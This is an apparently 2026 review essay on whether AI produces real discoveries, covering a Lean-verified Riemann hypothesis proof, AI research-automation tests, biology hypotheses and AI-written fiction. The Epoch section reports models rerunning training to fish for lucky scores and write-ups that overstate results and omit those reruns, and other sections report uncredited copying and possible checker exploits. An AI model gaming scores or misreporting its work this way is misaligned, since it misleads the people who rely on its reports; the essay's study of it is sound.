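When Lean checks a proof, a small program called the kernel makes sure that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. There are still ways for a checked proof to mislead people, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions about them just eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day of Alpöge's release:

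1. **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users share, and experts had vetted the wording.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. **Does it prove that statement and not a similar one?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
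4. **Does it exploit a bug in the checker?** Several kernels in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

Checking that a Lean statement means what mathematicians intend is harder than it sounds. Lean gives every function a value even where mathematicians would call it undefined, so 1/0 equals 0. In one project, such a "junk" value changed the meaning of a theorem, and the team noticed only halfway through. The Riemann statement was in the library before this proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

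The fourth question matters because past bugs in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a motivated AI could exploit such weaknesses, but he noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had. After these checks, the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers shared an unnoticed fault. The communities declared "full confidence" in it. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis but does not mention the generalised version Alpöge also announced, which concerns a larger family of functions.

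*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. The code does not explain why the hypothesis is true, and Alpöge's short note is no substitute for a written proof. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note read as if an insane person had written it, and that "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

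### The human proof announced the same day

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). He described the 940-page draft as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been studying it for months, and the plan had been to polish it for a year before announcing it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft that they had found with the help of AI models. Mathematicians were still working through the draft in late November.

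If the draft can be repaired, it would show that a person could prove the hypothesis without a machine, and Masullo might have a claim to have proved it first. Claude's proof would still not be a copy, because the draft had not been public. Mathematicians could also compare the two proofs, which could help them judge how original Claude's is. Persiflage disliked that Vakil's post had set up a "battle" in the press between humans and machines, and thought that Vakil, as president of the American Mathematical Society, had implicitly endorsed the draft.

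### Does a proof nobody understands contain an idea?

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, rightly notes that a checked proof establishes a formal result, but that novelty, significance and the human contribution "require separate evidence". For the Riemann hypothesis, it is easy to show that the result is new because no accepted proof existed before, but this does not show that the method is new.

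Chu (2026), in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, wrote that mathematicians were in some sense where they had been the day before, since many were sure that the hypothesis was true but did not know how to prove it. This fairly describes what people knew on 20 November, but a proof can contain an idea before anyone has read it. Chu accepts that models can produce frontier research autonomously, and asks how much of the understanding will reach people.

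There is some indirect evidence that this proof contains one. Williams reports that in March Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they expect any proof to need either a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected link between distant fields. If that is right, the code contains one or the other, but experts can be wrong about what a problem needs. The proof's length isn't good evidence either, because a long proof may consist mostly of working through cases. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had a computer work through a huge number of them to prove that four colours are enough for any map.

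A first look at the code suggests that the proof relies more on heavy theory than on case-checking. Tao's early impression was that it draws on the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which links number theory to the study of symmetry. Another number theorist thought it used most of the field's work from the past 50 years. Those ingredients fit the remix view, but anyone would expect them in a human proof too. Nobody will know whether the model added a new idea until somebody can explain the argument, which Aaronson expects to take years.

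Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. When AI translates an argument into Lean, it may prove the same theorem by a different route, so readers could admire an idea in the paper that no computer has checked.

### Credit and copying

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, five experts accepted the proof but found that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The missing credit makes the model's contribution look larger than it was, but it does not make the theorem less new.

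First Proof's referees caught a clearer case in June. Three systems solved a problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar one. Several solutions followed the earlier paper's phrasing line by line and reused its terminology and labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a human who submitted this would have faced a charge of plagiarism. Citations have improved since, but in October the referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

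Timothy Gowers wrote that OpenAI's model used highly non-trivial human mathematics to disprove the unit distance conjecture, but that no human should get credit for the solution. These points are compatible, since mathematicians routinely build on other people's theorems and get credit for the new step as long as they say where the rest came from.

Mossel complains that training data is unpublished. Outsiders who cannot search the data cannot reliably tell which steps in a proof are new. Language models have been described both as reasoning from existing work to new results and as reproducing other people's work without attribution, which in science is plagiarism. Which description a lemma supports depends on whether the training data contains a near-duplicate. A model can make this worse when it reports that it could not find a result by searching and the user then declares the result new.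 Mossel also points out that companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. With the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders could not try to repeat the work at all, because Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude.

I find it hard to believe that models plagiarised whole proofs of famous problems. Specialists had looked for a proof of VP ≠ VNP since the late 1970s, and it would be stranger for a complete one to have sat unnoticed on the web than for a model to have come up with one. Mossel's argument is much stronger for individual steps. First Proof's referees recognised the borrowed proof because the person who wrote it had also set the problem. Nobody has that advantage with 17 million lines of code, so a clever lemma from an obscure paper could easily pass as the model's own.

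Mossel suggests comparing how well models do on older and newer knowledge. First Proof comes close to testing them on newer knowledge, and its results suggest that the models reasoned, though they also copied some work without credit.

### Theorems and understanding

*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) accepts that the theorems are real but raises a different objection. Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. People use their understanding to decide which questions and definitions are worth pursuing. That work produces theorems, and reading, explaining and teaching them produces more understanding, which starts the cycle again. AI has made producing theorems much faster, but the rest of the cycle still takes people years, so a field could gain theorems faster than ever while its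 mathematicians understand less.

Collas cites a precedent that involved no AI, William Thurston's work on the theory of foliations. Thurston proved so much so quickly in this field, his first, that colleagues advised one another to stay away. The field emptied within a couple of years, although plenty remained to be discovered. Tao (2026) expressed a similar worry about Navier–Stokes five days before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that the answer itself would hardly change weather forecasting, and that a solution generated mainly by AI might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

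This is a view about what mathematics is for, and no theorem could refute it. But Collas goes too far in writing that a machine's proof adds nothing to the field's understanding until someone has worked through it again. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those that depend only on the original hypothesis became unconditional on 21 November, before anyone could explain the proof. People now know more about prime numbers, even if they don't yet understand why the hypothesis holds.

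Collas also proposes four questions for any company that announces a theorem: Is the full argument public? Who chose the problem and its wording? Who checked the result independently? Is there a named person to answer questions? The Riemann proof does fairly well on these. Its code is public, though its explanation is not. The problem's wording was fixed in advance, outsiders checked the proof, and Alpöge can answer questions. OpenAI's papers fail on the last question because they have no named author.

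A person chose the problem for every result in this section. Yates compares the Riemann proof to AlphaGo's move 37, which Wolf had already dismissed as a straight-A student's answer to somebody else's question. Collas wrote in August that no system yet chose which definitions were worth making, but conceded that nothing known rules out a system doing so. No result here contradicts Wolf's or Collas's claim, but neither claim has been tested much. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, and wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can find them.

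## Discovery where no automatic check exists

A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no program can do the same for an explanation of a disease or a theory of how models learn. People have to judge whether the idea is new, whether the experiments test it and whether it matters. Patel's question of why models had not connected known facts into a discovery was about fields like these, and so was much of Wolf's complaint that models don't ask new questions.

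Lin quotes policies of two scientific publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, that were in force in April 2026 and describe language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this description treats creativity as all or nothing, and suggests asking which tasks a particular system performs reliably. The most careful tests of this kind come from AI research, where a model can run its own experiments without a laboratory.

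### Reinventing a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether models can invent a new way to train models. The goal was to match a method invented by humans, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours on specialised chips (GPUs), worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The models had to come up with a method, program it, analyse the results and keep going until they beat a strong existing method.

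Epoch measured success as a share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a model whose method scored 51.5 would have achieved 15%. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the parts of the method that the rules allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

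Both models' write-ups overstated the results, and anyone who trusted them would have counted two discoveries. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model, but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the older work behind them.

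This test had a numerical score, but Epoch's researchers still had to read the code and transcripts to tell a real gain from a lucky run, or a new method from an old one.

By the time they finished, newer models had come out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention where the method came from, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original score.

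These extra runs make the main result harder to interpret. If models that know the answer also fall short, then the first two failed partly because they lacked skill at carrying out an idea, and the test does not measure invention alone. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because it is one of the ideas that worked, and many human researchers with the same budget would have found nothing as good. The study is still fair evidence against the view that current models can already replace the people who invent training methods.

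### Two questions from unpublished papers

Answers to many research questions cannot be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had an AI agent, a model that works through a long task with software tools, write its own paper on each question. The answers were not online, so the agent could not look them up. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's version.

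One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a prediction model was built for. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits and full web access.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
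|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

Both papers did at least as well on originality as on any other criterion, which counts against the remix view. Both graders found the agent's first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems came later, when the agent tested these hypotheses on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the results disappointed, and moved on to something less ambitious. On the personas question, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, it rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge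 leap".

The agent's AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders and never recommended acceptance. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Kirgis and colleagues connect this with language models' known failure to question the premise of a request, which resembles Wolf's point about straight-A students. But people supplied the questions here too, so the study did not test whether a model can find a good question by itself.

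The agent repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors it could not fix. It also made a minor finding that interested the graders. Researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

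Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Their co-authors also disagree about whether the agent lacked creativity or committed too early. A repeat of the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, went wrong in similar ways. However, Sol spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, while Opus had left more than half unspent. The researchers could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. That limit may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch's test.

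AI-written papers have passed blind review. One of three papers by Sakana AI's AI Scientist submitted to a 2025 workshop scored above the acceptance threshold, and another conference accepted a paper by a system called Zochi, prepared with some human help, for its main proceedings. These results contradict the claim that no AI-written paper could satisfy expert reviewers. But acceptance depends partly on which committee reviews a paper. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and about half the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers, which cost little to produce, and report only the successes.

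### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

The better cases for the models come from biology, where researchers can confirm an idea by experiment, though not with a program. In February 2025 Google introduced AI co-scientist, a system that uses its Gemini model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. The question was how the same pieces of DNA, which move between bacteria inside protein shells, had reached so many species. The team's experiments had shown that the shells pick up tails from a variety of viruses, each able to infect different bacteria. Within two days the system ranked this explanation first.

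The laboratory result came before the model's suggestion, so the model did not lead anyone to it. The idea was also partly in print. A 2023 paper by the same group had shown that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the researchers included it in the material they gave the system. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had been published, but in separate pieces. The suggestion is still a small example of what Patel asked for, a new connection between known facts, though the researchers had given the model one of the main facts.

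In another trial, Gary Peltz of Stanford University asked the system for ways to treat liver scarring. It suggested three kinds of drug target, and Peltz picked two more. In human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, drugs aimed at two of the system's three targets reduced scarring, while drugs aimed at Peltz's targets did not help. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. A specialist told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to act against scarring, so the result is better evidence that the system chose well than that it had a new idea.

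A result that Google and Yale University announced in October 2025 has a stronger claim to novelty. Their researchers had trained a language model on text and on gene activity in individual cells. They wanted a drug that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and picked silmitasertib. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug and a low dose of the immune signal together raised a marker of this visibility by about 50%, and the drug alone had no such effect. Google said nobody had reported this effect before.

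People chose the goal, designed the simulated comparison and decided which prediction to test. But the prediction was new and held up in cultured cells, which is enough to refute the claim that such a model can only return known facts. The result is still far from a treatment, and even further from the Nobel-level discovery in Marcus and Brundage's bet.

### Models that have read only old books

Misra claimed that a model trained on earlier physics would never find relativity, which would be a much larger step. Researchers can't test this with ordinary models because the models' training data already includes the theory, and Panchekha notes that the same is true of calculus and evolution.

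Disguising a discovery does not fully solve the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the existing picture. Three of the five cases were historical and two were invented. With the real names shown, the model was right 87% of the time. When the researchers changed the names, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. Relativity was the exception. The model got it right every time, because the expression

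(1 − v²)^(−1/2)

gives relativity away whatever anyone calls the variables. The experiment had only 60 trials per condition and used a fairly small model, but it shows how easily memory can pass for insight.

Another way is to use recent papers. *InquiTree* (2026) tests agents on research steps from 30 papers, some published before a model's training cutoff and some after, much as programmers tested GPT-4 on old and new Codeforces problems. The agents did worse on the later papers, but some of the cutoffs are estimates, and the newer papers might be harder.

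The direct test is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that Michael Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. Hla's notes on *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* list further training on old physics texts, then on example answers, and finally "discovery RL", or reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. Whoever writes the examples and rewards for the last two stages knows what Einstein found, and could give hints without meaning to.

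The training cutoff of Hla's *GPT-1905* suits Misra's claim about absolute time better than Misra's own cutoff of 1915. The model's training data, about 40 billion tokens published before 1905, includes Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for a test on relativity, but the model could be tested on later inventions.

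A single modern footnote in a scanned book could spoil such a test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One check measures how surprising a model finds the description of each event, in bits per byte of text:

−log₂ p(description) / number of bytes

For models trained on old text, measured surprise rises around the cutoff date and stays higher afterwards, as it should. The other check is to ask the model about each event. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text leaked into the training data.

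Nobody has yet announced a dated-text model that derived relativity. This is weak evidence about whether one could, because these models are tiny by current standards, and a model of that size trained on modern text would struggle with research physics too. Misra's prediction is still open, because he allowed his imaginary model unlimited computing power. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's developers were aiming for a model at the level of GPT-3 by the summer of 2026, and thought they could eventually collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. It also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the same test for general relativity with a cutoff of 1911. The supply of old text, which nobody can add to, may limit the test more than the supply of chips.

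### A widening gap or a delay

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. A growing gap is plausible because reinforcement learning works best when a verifier can score millions of attempts, so developers can improve models at proofs and programs much faster than at choosing a research direction. Kapoor and colleagues cite the rejected papers as evidence, but Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on that study, so it is not independent support. One round of tests in 2026 also cannot show that a gap is growing. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which could show whether it is.

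The contrary view is that models will manage open-ended work too, only later, as the same trend continues. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases this view on the growing length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts that length at about 30 seconds in 2022 and about 12 hours in 2026, an increase of 1,440 times, or a doubling roughly every four and a half months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, the evaluation group that makes these measurements, was still finding rapid improvement in November, but that the abilities are getting harder to measure. The trend comes from well-defined tasks, so it doesn't settle whether models will improve as much on vague ones.

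Epoch has tested models on its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models scored 65% on average. In an earlier trial that February, models failed every task one of Epoch's researchers gave them. The two trials used different tasks, so the improvement is hard to measure, but people who expect a delay would predict this kind of change.

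AI companies report faster progress internally. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt, and Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research. Outsiders can't check either account, and Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the release does not mention Sol's part in training Luna.

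Ease of checking doesn't fully explain which public discoveries have sped up either. METR's *Q* (2026) found in August that the discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, but that optimisations, such as faster programs, showed no dramatic change, even though a faster program is very easy to check. Progress may also depend on the depth of the idea. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI-optimised program that ran more than 15% faster than the best human version. Experts found its strategy similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". The same post contrasts such gains with Muon, a training method that came from original human research and cut the time to train a small language model by 21%. Models can still do well when the measure is clear and they have many tries. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the company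 Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human record for training a small language model. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, with some runs lasting eight days.

How long the gap lasts may depend on whether AI can learn to judge research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a model able to recognise good papers could serve as the missing verifier, and reinforcement learning could then improve open-ended research much as it improved proofs. Their AI reviewers found many of the right faults but rated the papers more generously than the experts did. Since both papers deserved rejection, the test could not show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

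## Long fiction judged by readers, editors and prizes

No program can check whether a novel is good, and readers disagree about novels far more than referees disagree about proofs. Critics have claimed that a model can't keep a long story coherent, so characters change names or reappear after dying, that its stories aren't worth reading, and that it has nothing to say, however well it writes. A critic who is wrong about coherence could still be right about the other two claims.

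### What people said models could not write

The predictions about coherence were the most precise. Around 2021, Carlini expected next-token training to fail to produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs. In October 2025, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon wrote in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* that a language model "in its current form" could not automatically balance coherence, quality and plot across thousands of words. They presented this as a current limit, adding that overcoming it was "merely a matter of time".

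Claims about quality were vaguer. In January 2023, the columnist Sean Thomas predicted that AI would end writing. Thomas (2026) recalls in *Did AI write the French book of the year?* that writers answered that human creation was unique, and technical readers told him that AI was only a glorified next-word predictor. The novelist Vauhini Vara, quoted by Chakrabarty and colleagues, described ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat" and pointed out that great endings aren't upbeat. Salman Rushdie came closer to offering a test in 2025, when he said that models had no sense of humour and that writers would be in trouble once a model wrote a funny book.

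The claim that models have nothing to say is mostly Chiang's, who argued that language needs an intention to communicate.

### How models lost the thread

GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 English words of input and output combined. To produce a longer story, a program had to drop the oldest text as new text arrived, a method called a rolling window. If a character's brother dies in the first paragraph and the story is now 2,000 words long, the death is no longer in the model's input, and the model may write the brother as alive. The model also chose one token at a time without planning an ending, and any mistake became part of the text it then had to continue.

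*Re3* (2022) describes software that tackled both problems without changing GPT-3 itself:

1. **Plan.** The model turns a short premise into a setting, a list of characters and an outline.
2. **Draft.** For each part of the outline, the software writes a fresh prompt that reminds the model of the plan and of what has happened so far, and the model continues the story.
3. **Rewrite.** The model produces several alternative continuations, and the software ranks them and keeps the best.
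4. **Edit.** The software makes small corrections where the new passage contradicts an earlier one.

The stories ran to 2,000–2,500 words, about ten times as long as those of earlier systems. The share that human judges found to have a coherent overall plot was 14 percentage points higher than for rolling-window stories of similar length. Both methods used the same model, so the gain came from planning and revision.

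*DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) moved still more of the work to the planning stage. Its software wrote a detailed outline with several levels, and a second component steered each passage towards its entry. For stories of several thousand words, human judges rated the system above Re3 by 22.5 percentage points on plot coherence, 28.2 on relevance to the outline and 20.7 on interest. These figures measure progress between two machines but don't show how far the stories were from a person's.

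Context windows then grew quickly. By late 2023 some commercial models accepted inputs of 128,000 tokens, enough for a whole novel. But the paper *LongWriter* (2024) found that such models rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words at a time, because the example answers they had trained on were short. Training them on longer examples raised the limit to more than 10,000 words.

The newest systems are designed to write book-length stories. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) compares ways of generating stories of 20 and 100 pages, including a single model and a system in which several models work together to build the plot from its characters. At 250 words a page, 100 pages is about 25,000 words, ten times the length of a Re3 story. A language model acted as editor, marking faults and scoring each story. People then checked 160 of the marked faults and 48 of the scores, and mostly found the model's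 reasoning sound. This is weaker evidence than the ratings for the 2022 systems, because checking whether an editor's note is fair is much easier than reading 100 pages and judging whether they are coherent.

Evaluations that use readers often compare machine-written stories only with one another. *BookWorld*, a 2025 system, won 75.36% of its comparisons with other methods, according to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field.

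*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that Ilinykh and colleagues asked models and people to tell a story based on the same sequence of film images, and measured five aspects of coherence. The human stories got the highest combined score. With another prompt, the models came close to people on some aspects but not on others. So models had not fully caught up even on this small task, although a lower score does not mean that their stories were incoherent.

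The best evidence about whole novels comes from a 2025 fantasy competition run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis, where a web novel called *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!* won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of prizes for works involving AI, the author said that generative AI had made a large majority of the novel. Readers are unlikely to vote for a serial that keeps contradicting itself. But the author may have planned the chapters and fixed contradictions, and outsiders don't know how much of this the author did.

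Contrary to both claims, then, models can stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and over several thousand words at least when software or a person supplies a plan. We don't yet know whether a model can write a coherent novel from a short request with nobody correcting it, because the experiments above either stop well short of a novel or rely on a machine as the main judge.

### Short passages in controlled tests

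Language models did badly in early tests of story quality. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had ten creative writers apply 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories, on things such as the ending, the characters and the originality of the idea. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The professional stories passed about 85% of the tests, and the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%, depending on the model.

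The following year, researchers compared GPT-4 with Patricio Pron, a prize-winning Argentine novelist. Pron and the model each made up 30 titles for imaginary films, and each wrote a synopsis for all 60. Literary critics and scholars gave 5,400 ratings, which clearly favoured Pron. GPT-4 did better with Pron's titles than with its own, so some of the originality in its best work was his. The researchers concluded that models were still far from challenging a top writer, and that making them larger would probably not be enough.

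In a 2025 study, Chakrabarty and colleagues hired graduates of leading American MFA programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of ChatGPT for each of 30 of these authors, meaning they trained it further on that author's complete works.

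The judges were 28 MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw one human and one machine passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

| Judges | Question | Chance of choosing a prompted model | Chance of choosing a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
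| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The study reports its main results as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic. The odds that an MFA-trained judge would choose the fine-tuned model for style were 8.16 times the odds of choosing the human. If p is the chance of choosing the machine, this ratio is

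(p / (1 − p))²

so 8.16 corresponds to a chance of 74%, or slightly less than three choices in four. The same formula gives the percentages for prompted models in the table.

The experts therefore strongly preferred human writing to that of ordinary chatbots. They preferred the fine-tuned models to the human writers about as strongly on style, but only slightly on quality. This seems to be because fine-tuning removed the chatbots' mannerisms. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the experts tended to reject those that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-written, partly because these were full of clichés. That pattern nearly disappeared after fine-tuning. Vara described ChatGPT's voice accurately, but further training can remove that voice. The training and writing cost a median of $81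 per author.

This also fits what the researchers in the Pron study expected. A model of the same size, not a larger one, won over the experts after it had trained on one writer's books.

General readers liked even the prompted passages, but they hardly agreed with one another. On a common measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their judgements of the prompted passages' quality scored 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Their 57% is evidence that many people don't mind a chatbot's prose, but it isn't good evidence that the prose meets a standard they share.

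The contest also favored the models because it tested imitation. A model trained on everything Han Kang has published in translation has an obvious advantage at sounding like her, whereas the MFA graduates had spent years developing their own styles. The models' lead was much smaller on quality than on style. The preference for fine-tuned models shows that trained readers can prefer a machine's new passage to a trained writer's, which many critics of models' prose would not have expected. It does not show that the models are original, because a successful imitation is derivative almost by definition.

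All three experiments used short texts. A 450-word passage doesn't have to resolve a plot or show a character changing, and readers who enjoy one page might be bored by 300. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the length by arguing that novelists build a book piece by piece and have to keep up voice and quality on every page. Their argument supports the claim that a good novel needs good pages, but not that good pages are enough to make a good novel.

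### Can statistics measure originality?

Some researchers look for originality in the text itself. The human stories in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* had much higher perplexity than the models' stories, whichever language model did the measuring. Perplexity is a measure of how hard a text is to predict:

exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

The sum runs over all T tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. The paper suggests that the difference may support the intuition that human writing is more original and reflects deeper understanding.

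The result is a reasonable sign that models use safer words, which was Wolf's complaint when he contrasted the most likely item with the most interesting one. But a random list of words has higher perplexity than any novel, and spelling mistakes also raise it. The language models used to measure perplexity were also trained in much the same way as the models that wrote the prose, so model-written prose should be easy for them to predict.

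### Prizes with declared AI use

Awards and sales give evidence about whole books, but a book reaches readers only after an author, an editor and a publisher have worked on it. The most famous case may have involved very little AI. In January 2024 Rie Qudan (also spelled Kudan) won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's main literary awards, for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, and said that about 5% of the novel had involved ChatGPT. Yu reports that Qudan later put the figure at about one page of 143, or 0.7%. Qudan had used ChatGPT's output for the replies of an AI character, which were meant to sound like a chatbot's, so the prize is evidence of Qudan's own skill as a writer.

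Philippe Jaenada, who won the 2026 Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award, says in Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026) that he amused himself by hiding ten words of AI text in a long novel about an unsolved murder. Dozens of readers sent him guesses, but none found the words. The AI text makes a decent joke from an old French idiom for something harmless, literally that it "doesn't eat any bread", by adding that it doesn't put any on the table either. Jaenada had less success when he asked two chatbots whether a young woman's long hair or a Paris pavement would dry faster on a mild night. They gave absurdly precise answers that contradicted each other.

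Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award for short stories has long accepted AI-assisted entries. In 2026 its organisers counted 491 of 2,107 entries as partly made with AI, and three of the four winners in the general division had used it. The top prize winner, though, apparently used AI only to invent the name of a disease. Another winner started from material by ChatGPT, then fixed its pronouns and logic and replaced the ending. In 2022 the writer Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. The one that won a prize was mostly Ashizawa's own writing, unlike the other hundred, which were mostly written by AI. Critics would have predicted this result, though the models of the time were weak.

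A Chinese contest came closer to testing a machine's work. In 2023 Shen Yang entered a story for which AI had produced the prose, title, pictures and pen name over 66 rounds of prompting. The organiser knew this but hid it from the judges, who gave the story a second prize. Yu points out, however, that 18 stories shared second prize and that 90 of roughly 200 entries won a prize.

The AlphaPolis novel is stronger evidence because it won outright and readers had a vote. It refutes the claim that readers would never choose a long story written mostly by AI. AlphaPolis later cancelled the novel's printed edition and comic adaptation, and changed its rules. These decisions were about how the author had written the book, and don't show that readers were wrong to enjoy it.

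### The disputes of 2026

In 2026 several prizes went to fiction that people then claimed AI had written. Each of the four writers below denies the claim, or the prize's organisers have rejected it.

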